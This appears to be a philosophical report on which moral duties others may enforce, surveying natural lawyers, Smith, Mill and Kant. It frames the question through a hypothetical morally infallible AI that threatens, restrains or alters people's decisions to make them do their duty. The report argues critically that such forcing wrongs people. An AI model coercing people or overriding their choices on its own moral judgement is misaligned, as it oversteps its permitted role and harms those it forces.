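# Enforceable and unenforceable moral duties, and whether a superior agent may force people to do what they ought

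## The question and the terms it needs

Many moral traditions hold that people may use force to exact some duties but not others. Bystanders may drag a man off the stranger he is beating, and a court may make a debtor pay. But hardly anyone thinks a host may force a guest to be grateful, even though ingratitude can be wrong. Philosophers call duties like the debtor's enforceable and duties like the guest's unenforceable. They disagree about which duties are enforceable and what could justify the distinction.

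The distinction between enforceable and unenforceable duties is especially hard to maintain when the enforcer is far more capable than the people it forces. Imagine an AI that knows what each person morally ought to do and acts only on correct morality, never on self-interest or an owner's orders. It can make people comply by issuing threats that everyone believes, by locking a door or holding back an arm, and perhaps by directly altering what someone is about to decide. Suppose it uses these powers only to make people do their duty. Does it wrong them, and if so, may they resist?

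This report assumes that the AI knows what people morally ought to do, although no existing system does. Many everyday worries about enforcing morality concern fallible enforcers, who get the facts wrong or mistake their prejudices for principles. Those worries are reasonable, but setting them aside makes it easier to see a separate question about force itself. If the AI is right that a man ought to keep his promise, does it follow that the AI may force him to keep it?

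### Duties, reasons and rights

A moral duty is a requirement whose violation is wrong. A mere reason also counts in favour of an act, but one may ignore it without doing wrong. In *What are Duties?*, Cruft (2026) gives the example of a neighbour whose grey exterior walls make the street uglier, and who has a reason to repaint but no duty to. Cruft also doubts that anyone may enforce a mere reason. A legislature can decide to enforce one by law, but doing so turns the reason into a duty. An AI that enforces only duties would therefore leave alone a good deal of decent behaviour, such as making tea for a thirsty colleague.

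Most duties can give way to something more important. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to rush a neighbour to hospital goes against a duty for a good enough reason. Philosophers call such a duty *pro tanto*, meaning that it is a real duty but other considerations can outweigh it. A person's duty *all things considered* is what they must do once everything relevant has been weighed. The AI knows people's duties all things considered, so it would not force this person to keep the lunch promise.

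Many duties are *directed duties*, which one person owes to another in particular. Violating a directed duty wrongs the person to whom it is owed, so wronging someone is more specific than acting wrongly. In one of Cruft's examples, damaging a rock formation is arguably wrong without wronging anybody, though some philosophers think that every duty is owed to someone.

When one person owes a duty to another, the second person usually has a *claim-right*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights says that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's claim to her wages and her employer's duty to pay her are therefore the same relation. Some philosophers question this equivalence. Cruft thinks that people owe gratitude to their benefactors even though the benefactors have no right to it, and Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral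 claim rights*, argues that the notion of a claim-right has too many readings to pick out one distinctive moral position. The right that matters most for the AI is less contentious. People ordinarily have a claim-right that others not use force on them, so an enforcer has to explain why that right does not rule out the use of force.

### Persuasion, coercion and compulsion

When someone is about to neglect a duty, others can, for example, remind them, argue with them, or step in forcibly (Barry and McTernan, 2022, *A Puzzle of Enforceability*). The philosopher Joel Feinberg arranged such techniques on a scale from most to least forceful, described in the course handout *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026). Compulsion makes the alternative to complying impossible, as when a locked door or an irresistible grip leaves the person nothing to decide. Coercion leaves the alternative physically possible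 but attaches a threat to it, so the victim still chooses between complying and suffering the threatened consequence. Persuasion changes what the person believes or wants without changing their options.

With an unwilling debtor, the AI could explain what he owes and why (persuasion), threaten to cut off his electricity (coercion), or move the money itself (compulsion). *Forcing* covers both coercion and compulsion. The boundary between those two is blurred. Soldiers who drive a prisoner forward with bayonets are both pushing and threatening him, and a terrible enough threat leaves so little choice that it shades into compulsion. An AI with overwhelming power could make such threats.

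Not everyone uses the words this way. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* separates physical coercion, which uses force on the body, from volitional coercion, which works mostly through threats. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped most of the later debate, used "coercion" only for cases that work through the victim's will, and most later writers followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. It is simplest to keep "coercion" for threats and "compulsion" for direct intervention, physical or mental.

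Philosophers also differ over whether coercion is wrong by definition. Some count a threat as coercive only if it is illegitimate, so an employer who threatens to fire an employee for not doing her job does not coerce her. On that usage, asking whether an AI may coerce people would amount to asking whether it may make illegitimate threats, and the answer would be no by definition. A morally neutral usage leaves the question open. Kiener contrasts a robber who threatens to shoot unless he gets the money with a police officer who threatens to shoot unless the suspect drops the gun. On the neutral usage both coerce, but the officer does so legitimately.

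According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, direct physical force is good at preventing people from acting but usually bad at making them perform a particular act. Guards can keep a prisoner in a cell much more easily than they can make him write a letter, because they can only act on his body from outside. An AI might not have this limit, since if it could intervene in his decisions, it could also make him write the letter.

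### What makes a duty enforceable

A duty is enforceable, or *enforcement-apt* in Barry and McTernan's term, if its bearer can be liable to forcible interference when this is necessary to ensure compliance. A person is liable in this sense if necessary and proportionate force does not wrong them.

The definition covers force only when it is necessary, so it does not justify force where a reminder would be enough. Even if somebody may enforce a duty, it does not follow that everybody may. Eskens (2024), in *Expressive Duties Are Demandable and Enforceable*, holds that enforcement presumptively violates the rights of the person subjected to it. An enforcer must at least have good evidence that the person will probably not comply, and must also have the standing to enforce, which some agents may have and others lack. An AI this capable would presumably have the evidence, but that would not show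 that it had the standing.

Eskens also counts deception as a means of enforcement, alongside physical force and coercion. In one example, a bystander gets a reluctant man to rescue someone from a fire by falsely promising him a large reward. On this account, an AI that got people to do their duty only by lying to them would still be enforcing it. Enforcing a duty is different from demanding that someone fulfil it. Someone who demands that a friend keep a promise puts pressure on the friend's deliberation, with an implicit prospect of blame, whereas an enforcer interferes with the friend's options by making it harder or less attractive not to comply.

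Eskens distinguishes three things people can mean when they call a duty unenforceable. They may mean that enforcing it is impossible, because no threat or push could get it fulfilled (the "conceptual" sense). Some philosophers think this of duties to express remorse sincerely, since nobody can summon an emotion at will. People may also mean that enforcing the duty is self-defeating, because force destroys the point of the act (the "constitutive" sense). Claudia Card, whom Eskens cites, suggested that expressions of gratitude are meaningless when extracted by force. Finally, people may mean that enforcing the duty is wrong (the "normative" sense). Eskens means *pro tanto* wrong, so forcing someone could still be permissible in special circumstances.

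A duty can be unenforceable in one of these senses but not in another, and claims of impossibility and pointlessness are often too sweeping. Eskens describes a woman, Amy, who spreads a rumour that costs a co-worker his job. She regrets it but is too ashamed to face him. When she tries to slip away from a party he is attending, a friend blocks her path and pushes her back into the room, knowing that this will make her apologise. Enforcement is possible here, and Eskens argues that the apology keeps some of its value because Amy wanted to make it all along. The question about the AI mainly concerns the normative sense. The AI's powers might greatly enlarge the range of duties it can enforce, and it might be clever enough to avoid spoiling the acts it forces, but neither ability would make the forcing permissible.

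A type of duty can be unenforceable, or only a single instance of it. A type is unenforceable if something in its nature or structure makes enforcing it always impossible, self-defeating or *pro tanto* wrong. A single instance can be unenforceable because of the circumstances. In Eskens's view, the duty not to harm people is an enforceable type, yet nobody can enforce it when they have no means of doing so. This distinction matters more when the enforcer is a superior agent. If people leave certain duties unenforced only because they are too far away, or would have to do too much damage to intervene, a sufficiently capable AI could remove those obstacles one by one, but no amount of capability would make it possible or permissible to enforce a type of duty that is unenforceable by its nature.

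### Four cases

Suppose a man is about to assault a stranger. If any duty is enforceable, his duty not to assault the stranger is, and Cruft lists it with the duties not to kill or torture.

A bather sees a child drowning and could pull the child out with almost no effort or risk. Cruft also counts emergency rescue as an enforceable duty. In Eskens's variant, the rescuer can save either Dan or Dunya, and saving either would fulfil her duty. If she is unwilling to save anyone, Eskens thinks others may force her to save Dan, even though she was free to choose Dunya. A duty can be enforceable even when the person who has it can choose how to fulfil it.

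A rich man gives nothing to people in severe need, though he could save lives with money he would barely miss. Some people accept that he has a duty to help but deny that others may force him to. Barry and McTernan call this position more controversial than the corresponding one about marriage.

In the last case, a woman in a monogamous marriage is about to be unfaithful. Many people are sure that she has a duty to her husband and just as sure that nobody may compel her to fulfil it. This conviction is strong enough that philosophers use it to test other theories. Thaysen argues in *Infidelity and the Possibility of a Liberal Legal Moralism* that Michael Moore's version of legal moralism, the view that the law should enforce morality as such, implies that states should criminalise infidelity. Anyone who cannot accept that implication has to revise Moore's theory.

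No obvious scale separates the enforceable duties from the unenforceable ones in these cases. The unfaithful wife owes her duty to one definite person, she knows exactly what it requires, and breaking it may cause great misery. The rich man can choose whom to help, and whether he helps may matter far more. Barry and McTernan call the problem of explaining such contrasts the puzzle of enforceability, and they examine three strategies for solving it.

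### The argument

There is a fairly simple argument that the AI must sometimes hold back, and that people may resist it if it does not.

1. There are moral duties that others may not enforce.
2. Anyone who forces a person to fulfil such a duty wrongs that person.
3. An agent that wrongs people in this way does not act on correct morality.
4. A person whom someone wrongs by force may resist that force, within limits.

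Here "may not" and "wrongs" express verdicts all things considered. Perhaps some catastrophe would justify forcing a wife to be faithful. In that case others may enforce her duty, so the premises, which cover only duties that others may not enforce, would not apply to it.

We can assume for now that her duty is unenforceable in ordinary circumstances. If the AI locks the front door to keep her in, then by the second premise it wrongs her, and by the third it does not act on correct morality. But the AI in the scenario acts *only* on correct morality, so it does not lock the door. Because it knows the whole of morality, it knows that she ought to stay faithful and, separately, that it ought not to make her do so.

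An AI that locks the door anyway no longer fits the description. It may still be right about what she ought to do, but it is acting wrongly, and the fourth premise allows her to try to get out. The premise doesn't specify how far she may go, such as whether she may break the lock or disable the AI. So either the AI refrains from enforcing unenforceable duties, or it acts wrongly and the people it forces may resist.

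The argument assumes that the AI can wrong people. Cruft leaves open whether AI systems can have duties at all, but the scenario needs the assumption because it is hard to see how an agent without duties could act on correct morality or depart from it.

The argument does not protect the man who is about to assault a stranger, because his duty is enforceable and so falls outside the second premise. If the AI has the standing to stop him and uses no more force than it must, it does not wrong him by restraining him, and the fourth premise does not entitle him to resist. The bather is probably in the same position. The rich man's case depends on whether duties to help people in severe need are enforceable, which is disputed. If they are, the argument does not protect him or anyone else who could give but does not. How much freedom the argument secures depends on how many duties are unenforceable,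 and Cruft notes that some theorists think none are.

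## How natural lawyers, Smith and Mill divided duties by whether force may exact them

The division between enforceable and unenforceable duties entered modern philosophy through the natural lawyers, who held that reason can discover moral rules that bind all human beings, whatever the laws of their own state. Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, traces the early modern origin of the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. He observes that Grotius and his successors thought of morality as a system of rules much like the law of a state. This view of morality raises the question of which rules someone may enforce.

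### Grotius on strict right and fitness

In *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), Grotius uses the word "right" in several senses. One is a rule. *Hutcheson's Theory of Obligation* (Walschots 2022) cites Grotius's definition of natural right as a dictate of reason that shows which acts are morally necessary and which are morally base. Another is something a person has that entitles them to own or do something, and this is the sense that matters for enforcement. Grotius calls such a right perfect when it is a "faculty", and less perfect when it is only an "aptitude", or fitness. A lender has a faculty to demand his money back. A poor man of good character may be very fit to receive a rich man's generosity, but he cannot claim the money as his.

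Grotius was mainly interested in when war is just, so he applied the distinction to rulers. A ruler may fight to recover what another ruler owes him in strict justice. If the other ruler owes him something only out of generosity, gratitude, compassion or charity, he may not demand it by arms, just as he could not sue for it in court. A king who once sent grain to a starving neighbour may not invade when the neighbour later refuses to return the favour. For Grotius, strict justice means leaving people what belongs to them and giving them what one owes them, so someone who uses force to recover his own property takes nothing that belongs to the other person. Fitness concerns how people should hand out things that are theirs, so using force to exact it would take from them what belongs to them.

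According to *Samuel Pufendorf and the Right of Necessity* (2012), Grotius thought that extreme need revives everyone's original right to use the earth's goods. On this view, a starving man who takes bread from a full granary is not an exception, because the bread is common property again and he isn't enforcing the owner's duty of charity.

### Pufendorf on what society needs

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf applied Grotius's contrast to duties as well as rights. In *The First Book on the Duty of Man and Citizen* (1673), he distinguishes a wide kind of justice, which includes duties that nobody could exact by force or by a lawsuit, from a narrow kind, which covers only what people can demand by right. In his strict sense, a person injures another by deliberately refusing what the other can demand by right, taking what the other rightly holds, or inflicting a harm he had no right to inflict.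 Someone who refuses to repay a loan therefore injures the lender, but someone who refuses a favour that he owed "out of mere humanity" injures nobody, even if refusing is mean.

Pufendorf bases the division on what social life requires. Perfect duties, such as the duty not to harm others, contribute to the "very being" of society, while imperfect duties contribute only to its "well-being". People may therefore use severe means to exact perfect duties, but doing the same for imperfect ones would be "mere folly", because the remedy would be "more grievous than the disease". If neighbours could beat each other for being unfriendly, they would presumably be worse off than if they put up with it.

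This reason depends on weighing the harm of using force against the harm of leaving a duty unfulfilled, and Pufendorf accepts that the balance can change in an emergency. He holds that a wealthy person has an imperfect duty to relieve people who are in want through no fault of their own, and that normally nobody may force him to do it. But when their need is extreme, they may recover what they need as if it were a debt. They should first complain to a magistrate, but if there is no time, they may take what is at hand, openly or in secret. They may do this only if the owner is not in equal need and they have no other way to get help. *Samuel Pufendorf and the Right of Necessity* compares this with the philosopher Jeff McMahan's account of liability in his work on killing in war. By failing to help, the owner becomes liable to have his property taken, which means that others do not wrong him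 by taking it.

Pufendorf preferred this account to Grotius's partly because, if the bread became common property again, the man who ate it would have no strict duty to repay the owner. Not everyone thinks he improved on Grotius. The article quotes Scott Swanson, who considers Pufendorf's account an example of "a deeply-held ethical belief in search of a plausible justification". Still, comparing the remedy with the disease gives Pufendorf a principled reason for the exception. It also means that he cannot tell from a duty's type alone whether anyone may enforce it.

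If an AI could make people treat each other kindly without hurting or frightening anyone, its remedy would be much less grievous than a beating. Pufendorf's reasoning might then allow it to enforce many duties that humans should leave unenforced. But according to the article, part of the harm is that force prevents people from displaying their virtue freely, and a gentler or more efficient AI would still do that harm.

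Pufendorf thinks that a superior can impose an obligation on people only if he has both the power to harm those who resist and just grounds for limiting their freedom. With power alone, he can frighten them into obeying, but nothing holds them to it once the fear has gone. The grounds Pufendorf accepts are surprisingly generous. It is enough that people have agreed to the superior's control, that he has greatly benefited them, or that he wishes them well, can provide for them better than they can themselves, and actually claims control over them. A benevolent AI that took charge of people could perhaps meet that last condition. In the contents of his larger work, though, Pufendorf denies that the power to impose obligations comes from "bare Strength" or from "Excellency of Nature only", so an AI would need more than its abilities. He is also discussing who can create obligations, whereas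 the AI in the scenario enforces duties that people already have. On Grotius's view, as Walschots explains, those duties do not depend on any superior's will.

### Thomasius and Wolff

Christian Thomasius, a German jurist who began as a follower of Pufendorf, distinguished three kinds of rule in his *Foundations of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1705). Under the rules of the honourable, people should do to themselves what they would want others to do to themselves, which brings inner peace. Under the rules of the decorous, they should treat others as they would like others to treat them, which wins goodwill. Under the rules of the just, they must not do to others what they would not want others to do to them, which keeps outward peace. A man who drinks himself into a stupor breaks a rule of the honourable, a man who never visits his sick friend breaks a rule of the decorous, and a thief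 breaks a rule of the just.

Thomasius thought that only the rules of the just are enforceable, for two reasons. He considered breaches of the outward peace the worst evil that people can do each other, and thought that compulsion can prevent them. He also thought that nobody can be made to observe decorum, because forced behaviour is no longer decorous. This second reason is close to Eskens's "constitutive" sense of unenforceability. Kant later drew his own line between outward law and inner virtue.

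Christian Wolff, a younger contemporary of Thomasius, defined a perfect right as one that comes with a further right to compel the other person if he will not do what he owes. An imperfect right does not include this further right. An owner may therefore use force to get back stolen goods, but a beggar may only ask for alms. Wolff reasons that the person asked has to judge whether he can help without neglecting his other duties, and that nobody else has the authority by nature to overrule his judgement. If he has promised the beggar a fixed sum, he has given up the freedom to decide, and the beggar has a perfect right to the money.

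The definition is clear, but if "perfect" simply means "enforceable", then calling a right perfect cannot explain why force may be used to exact the matching duty. Wolff's point about judgement explains more. The AI would know exactly how much the rich man could spare, so it would not need him to work it out. But if the point is that the decision is his to make, the AI's better knowledge would not entitle it to decide for him.

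### Smith on justice and beneficence

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith bases the division on the feelings of an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker with no stake in the matter. He writes that beneficence is "always free". Nobody may exact it by force, and someone who merely lacks it does not deserve punishment. Justice is the virtue that people may exact by force, and those who violate it expose themselves to punishment.

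Smith argues from resentment, which he thinks nature gave human beings only for defence, so that they would fight off harm, retaliate for it and deter others from doing it. An impartial spectator sympathises with resentment when someone has done, or is trying to do, "real and positive hurt" to a particular person. If somebody only fails to do good, there is no attack to defend against. The spectator may well dislike or even hate him, but will not approve of using force on him. Smith says that the person who plans an injustice also recognises that his victim and other people may properly use force to stop him.

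Smith's main example is a man who refuses to help his former benefactor in need, though he could. Smith calls this the "blackest ingratitude", and he thinks gratitude comes closer than any other duty of beneficence to a complete obligation. Yet he holds that forcing the man to help would be even more improper than his refusal. The benefactor would dishonour himself by trying it, and it would be impertinent for a third person to interfere unless he were the superior of one of them. Smith says the same about cold fathers, disrespectful sons, unloving brothers, and a man who refuses to relieve misery when he could "with the greatest ease". Among equals, onlookers may advise and persuade such people but not force them.

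That last example looks very much like the case of the bather who watches a child drown. On Smith's view, a passer-by who is the bather's equal may beg him to save the child but may not threaten him. Many people will find this hard to accept, and it conflicts with Cruft's view that emergency rescue is enforceable. Smith could reply that refusing to rescue someone is horrible but inflicts no positive hurt. But if the passer-by could save the child by twisting the bather's arm, an impartial spectator might approve, even though the bather had attacked nobody. Smith's appeal to the spectator therefore depends on whether he is right about what the spectator would feel.

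Smith's rule against forcing beneficence holds between equals, but he allows that a superior may sometimes, with everyone's approval, oblige "those under his jurisdiction" to treat each other with a certain degree of kindness. The laws of all civilised nations, he says, make parents support their children and children support their parents. A magistrate has to promote the prosperity of the commonwealth and discourage vice as well as prevent injustice, so he may "command mutual good offices to a certain degree". Smith also argues that disobeying a sovereign is blameworthy and punishable even when he commands something morally indifferent, so it must be more punishable when he commands something that it was already very blameworthy to omit.

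But Smith thinks this duty of a lawgiver needs more "delicacy and reserve" than any other. Neglecting it altogether exposes the commonwealth to gross disorders, and pushing it too far destroys "all liberty, security, and justice".

Although the AI is nobody's equal, this passage doesn't show that it could command beneficence without holding an office, let alone compel it person by person. Smith's superior has jurisdiction over people and an office that someone has entrusted to him, not just greater wisdom or strength. If the AI held such an office, part of Smith's warning would matter less, because an AI that always acted on correct morality would not misjudge how far to go. The rest of the warning would still apply, since Smith implies that a lawgiver can go too far, and a perfect one would stop short of that.

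### Mill on exacting a duty like a debt

John Stuart Mill disagreed with Smith about what a duty is. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he claims that people call an act wrong only if they think the person ought to be punished for it, whether by the law, by the opinion of others, or by the person's own conscience. He concludes that people may exact every duty "as one exacts a debt". If they think nobody could rightfully exact an act, they may still admire those who do it, and perhaps despise those who don't, but they do not call it a duty or think it wrong to leave it undone.

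Mill knows that people often should not exact duties, because "reasons of prudence, or the interest of other people" may count against it. For example, he says people would be glad to see just conduct enforced "even in the minutest details" if they were not rightly afraid of giving a magistrate so much power over individuals. They would be gratified to see anyone with the power enforce it. When they leave an injustice alone, it is because enforcement would be dangerous or inconvenient. The unjust person "would not be entitled to complain" about being forced.

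Mill also accepts that some duties are imperfect. Charity is obligatory, he says, but the giver may choose the occasions and need not help any definite person or give at any particular time. Mill doesn't describe how people would exact charity, but his view leaves room for them to punish a man who never gives anything, at least with their disapproval. No individual beggar, however, could complain that the man had withheld something that belonged to him. Mill uses this to separate justice from the rest of morality. People may exact duties of both justice and beneficence, but only duties of justice correspond to a right in some assignable person.

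If Mill is right, the argument that the AI must sometimes hold back faces a serious problem. He can agree that others sometimes ought not to enforce a duty, but he denies that they wrong the person they force. An AI that locked the unfaithful wife in might act imprudently or harm other people, but *she* would have no complaint and so no ground for resisting. Mill's main prudential reason for not enforcing a duty, fear of the magistrate's power, would also largely disappear if everyone could rely on the AI to act correctly.

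Mill's reasoning has a gap, however. He starts by claiming that wrongdoers ought to be punished in some way, even if only by their own conscience, and concludes that others may rightfully compel people to do their duty. A woman who feels guilty about an affair has been punished in Mill's sense, but nobody has forced her to do anything. Perhaps every wrong act deserves at least guilt or blame, but it doesn't follow that others may prevent every wrong act by force. Cruft, who reads Mill as holding that all duties and only duties are enforceable, defends a revised version of the claim.

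Mill counts wrongful interference with people's freedom among the hurts that justice forbids, so he could say that some ways of exacting a duty are unjust to the person who has it. But he would then have to say which ones, and he could no longer claim that people forced to do their duty never have grounds for complaint.

### Three criteria

These authors appeal to at least three features of duties: definiteness (whether it is settled what someone must do and for whom), importance to social peace, and correspondence to a right. They often treat these features as if they always occurred together. Mill, for instance, first describes imperfect duties as those we may choose when to perform. He then gives what he calls the "more precise" account of the jurists, on which imperfect duties are those that give nobody a right, and goes on as if both accounts applied to the same duties. Salam finds twelve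 ways of drawing the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties in Kant's texts and argues that they are not entirely consistent.

These features do not always occur together. Pufendorf says in one heading that imperfect promises "lay an Obligation, but confer no Right". Someone might tell a friend that he will certainly help her move house on Saturday, but that he does not mean to give her any claim to his help. His duty is definite, yet she has no right to his help. Gratitude is also hard to classify, since Smith treats it as a form of beneficence that nobody may extort, whereas Mill calls it an acknowledged case of justice.

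The four cases come out differently depending on which criterion one uses.

| Duty | Is it definite? | Does social peace depend on it? | Does someone have a right to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to assault a stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To pull a drowning child out | Yes, if the bather is the only person there | Not on Smith's view; perhaps on Pufendorf's, because the need is extreme | Disputed |
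| To give to people in severe need | No, the giver can choose whom to help and when | Usually not, with Pufendorf's exception for extreme need | Not on Mill's view |
| To stay faithful in a monogamous marriage | Yes | Probably not, if one considers a single marriage | Apparently, since the spouses promised it |

Definiteness gives the usual answers about assault and rescue and explains why many people hesitate about the rich man. But it also implies that the wife's duty is enforceable, which few people believe. It is also unclear why definiteness should make force permissible, since knowing what a duty requires does not show that one may enforce it. And an indefinite duty can become definite. If the rich man has passed up every chance to give except one, he can no longer fulfil his duty on another occasion.

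The criterion of social peace seems to handle infidelity better, because society will survive one affair. But society will also survive one unpaid debt, and courts enforce debts. Pufendorf would reply that what matters is whether everyone complies. The criterion then depends on what would happen if everyone were unfaithful, and he may not have thought this harmless. In his chapter on reparation he lists the adulterer with the murderer, the ravisher and the thief. Still, making an adulterer pay for the damage afterwards is quite different from locking a door to prevent the adultery. The bather's duty is also a problem for this criterion, because the emergency exception that covers the drowning child also lets starving people take food from the rich man.

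Most natural lawyers and Mill decide whether a duty may be enforced by asking whether it corresponds to a right, and infidelity is the hardest case for this criterion. Mill says that it is unjust to break faith with anyone, so he should accept that a husband has a right to his wife's fidelity. He also says that to have a right is to have something whose possession society ought to defend. It seems, then, that society should defend the husband's possession of his wife's fidelity, which sounds terrible. But Mill allows society to protect rights through education and opinion as well as by law, so he could say that the husband's friends may condemn the wife but that nobody may lock her in. In that case, however, the husband's right does not settle whether anyone may use force to protect it.

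## Kant on right and the authorization to coerce

Unlike Mill, Immanuel Kant left no room in *The Science of Right* (1797) for a right that nobody may protect by force. He held that a right in the strict sense and an entitlement to compel "indicate the same thing". If a creditor has a right to his money, Kant argues, this means that the creditor may force the debtor to pay, not only that the debtor's own reason tells him to.

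The first half of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*, which English-speaking scholars usually call the *Doctrine of Right*, covers nearly all the directly political topics he wrote about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*. The second half, the *Doctrine of Virtue*, covers duties that Kant thinks no one can force another person to fulfil. He separates the two by asking what everyone's freedom requires. This gives him a reason against enforcing some duties, and that reason would hold even if the enforcer never made a mistake.

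### Freedom under universal law

Translators render the German word *Recht* as "right", but it has no exact English equivalent. Kant uses it for the conditions under which each person's outward freedom can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. He defines outward freedom as independence from being compelled by another person's choice, and thinks it is the only right people have by birth. This freedom is different from being able to do what one wants. If a storm keeps a woman at home, she can't go out as she wants, but she isn't subject to another person's choice, as she would be if someone locked her in.

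This definition excludes much of morality. Right concerns how people's actions affect one another, so it does not cover private thoughts. It also concerns the relation between one person's choice and another's choice, not another's wishes. A man who coldly disappoints his neighbour's hopes may be unkind, but he breaks no duty of right. What people are trying to achieve is also irrelevant to right. When a merchant buys stock, it matters whether the sale was consistent with both parties' freedom, not whether he will make a profit.

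According to Kant's Universal Principle of Right, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Kant adds that anyone who hinders such an action wrongs the person doing it. The action doesn't have to be morally good. Someone can be indifferent to other people's freedom, or even wish to violate it, and still do everything that right requires as long as he doesn't interfere with it. Ethics also requires him to make respect for right a principle of his conduct.

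### The hindering of a hindrance

Kant's argument that right includes an authorization to coerce takes up a single paragraph. We can set it out like this:

1. A wrong hinders freedom that could coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law.
2. Coercion also hinders freedom.
3. Whatever resists a hindrance to some effect promotes that effect.
4. So coercion that resists a wrong promotes freedom under a universal law, and is consistent with it.
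5. Whatever is consistent with freedom under a universal law is right.
6. So coercion that resists a wrong is right.

Suppose a man swings his fist at a stranger and a bystander grabs his arm. The bystander hinders only the man's freedom to hit someone, which no universal law could give everyone. Kant thinks it follows by the principle of contradiction alone that others may resist the violation of a right, so nobody who understands what a right is could deny this.

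Hirsch (2025), in *Legal Coercion as a Moral Problem*, explains why Kant might think that nothing more is needed. On his reading, Kant is really asking when people may *not* coerce. Pushing a person aside needs a justification that pushing a stone aside does not, because persons are ends in themselves, and coercion is the clearest way of using someone merely as a means. But each person's claim to protection has to be compatible with everyone else's, so an attacker cannot claim protection for a punch. Hirsch says that a wrongdoer is "in this respect" no longer a person worthy of protection from interference. The attacker keeps his protection in every other respect, so the bystander may stop his arm but may not take his wallet.

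The third step is the weakest, because resisting one hindrance can create others. The bystander could also stop the punch by shooting the attacker, or by driving a van through the crowd to reach him. Shooting him would hinder him far more than necessary, and driving through the crowd would hinder people who have done nothing wrong. The fourth step therefore holds only if the force does no more than cancel the wrong. Kant doesn't state this limit in the paragraph, but he needs it, because otherwise the coercion would itself be incompatible with everyone's freedom.

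### Prevention, threats and punishment

The argument fits physical prevention best. Kant's word *Zwang* covers both threats and physical force, but Hirsch argues that in this passage it can only mean physical force, because Kant is describing actual resistance to a wrongful act.

Kant's own example of the debtor goes a little further than prevention, however, because the creditor is trying to make the debtor pay. The argument can cover this if the debtor, by keeping the money, is already withholding something that the creditor has a right to. Taking the money then removes an existing hindrance. So an enforcer may sometimes make people act, as well as stop them, but only where someone else already has a right to what the act would provide.

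If the bystander may grab the attacker's arm, he may presumably threaten to do so first, since the threat leaves the attacker more choice than the grip does. But this only justifies threats to do what one could rightfully do anyway, and legal systems threaten much more than that. A thief who only had to give back what he stole would lose nothing by trying, so the state also threatens him with prison.

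Kant wants the law to make such threats. He says that all lawgiving joins a law to an incentive, and Willaschek (1997), in *Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics*, points out that Kant names external coercion as the incentive for juridical laws, the laws of right. Willaschek notes that threats will often be enough to make people obey these laws, but that in extreme cases it must be possible to enforce them physically.

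Punishment is harder to justify in this way. Once the thief has returned the goods and compensated the owner, the original hindrance is gone, and locking him up doesn't undo anything. *Sanctions and Coercion* (2025) follows the scholar Sharon Byrd in separating three elements of Kant's theory of punishment. The threat of punishment is meant to deter people. The state may carry out the threat only against someone who broke a law in force at the time. The principle of retribution fixes how severe the punishment should be. Deterrence does connect punishment with freedom, because a threat that was never carried out would soon stop protecting anyone. But the wrongs it prevents are mostly future wrongs by other people, and the argument about hindering a hindrance doesn't by itself show that the state may imprison this thief to prevent them.

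Hegel objected that basing punishment on threats treats a man like a dog at which someone raises a stick. According to *Sanctions and Coercion*, Kant can reply that the person threatened can also obey out of respect for the law, and that the state has to assume this when it holds him responsible. This reply seems reasonable for ordinary threats, but an AI would find it harder to defend threats this way if they were so terrible that nobody could think about anything else.

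Kant's shipwreck example suggests that it can be right to prevent an act that the law cannot punish. A drowning man pushes someone else off a plank to save himself. Kant thinks no criminal law could assign the death penalty for this, because an execution that may or may not happen later is less frightening than drowning now. He insists that the act is still wrong and only exempt from punishment. Somebody strong enough to hold the man back would presumably be permitted to do so, since he would be hindering a hindrance to freedom. An AI that could stop wrongs as they happened would therefore be using the kind of force that Kant's argument supports best, and would have little need for punishment, which the argument supports least.

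### Why virtue escapes force, and why the outward act does not

Kant gives two reasons why duties of virtue cannot be enforced. One is that they require people to have certain ends, above all their own perfection and the happiness of others. In the *Doctrine of Virtue* he argues that other people can force someone to do things that serve an end, but cannot force her to make that end her own. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2025) explains this by saying that adopting an end is, or at least begins with, a mental act. A bailiff can take a miser's money and give it to an orphanage, but that doesn't make the orphans' happiness one of the miser's ends.

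Kant's other reason concerns motives. Juridical and ethical lawgiving both make an action a duty, but juridical lawgiving accepts any incentive for doing it, including fear, while ethical lawgiving requires duty to be the incentive. A man who pays his debts only because he fears the bailiffs has done all that right requires, but not what ethics requires.

Willaschek raises a puzzle about laws that prescribe a motive. If a law orders a woman to act from duty and she tries to obey because she fears damnation, she isn't acting from duty. A further order to obey the first one from duty would raise the same problem. His solution is that Kant requires people to cultivate their characters by striving to make the thought of duty enough to move them. An enforcer could perhaps make her attend lessons in moral philosophy, but she would have to do the striving herself.

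An AI that could alter minds could make the miser care about orphans, which might seem to get around all this. Kant could answthat having an end means choosing it, so if an AI put the end there, however powerful it was, the AI chose it and the miser didn't. This answer isn't entirely convincing, because people pick up many of their ends from parents and friends, and we don't usually say that those ends belong to someone else. Even if Kant is right, it may not matter much to the orphans whether the miser's concern for them is truly his own.

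People in need can eat food bought with money that a bailiff took from someone, and it may not matter to them whether he cares about them. The claim that nobody can force virtue is therefore compatible with forcing every outward act that a virtuous person would perform. Kant accepts that the same act can be done from duty or under threat. Others may force a man to keep a contract, but *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* notes that Kant calls it a proof of virtue if he keeps it where no one may coerce him. If the loss of virtue is no objection to enforcing contracts, it is hard to see why it should be an objection to enforcing charity.

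Kant therefore needs a further reason, and his definition of right supplies one. The rich man who gives nothing to people in severe need does not hinder anyone's freedom. In a passage that Hirsch quotes, Kant says that failing to contribute to another person's happiness does not infringe that person's freedom. If the money is rightfully the rich man's and the AI takes it, the AI is the first to hinder anyone's freedom, so it is not hindering a hindrance. It wrongs him under the Universal Principle of Right, even though he ought to have given the money away.

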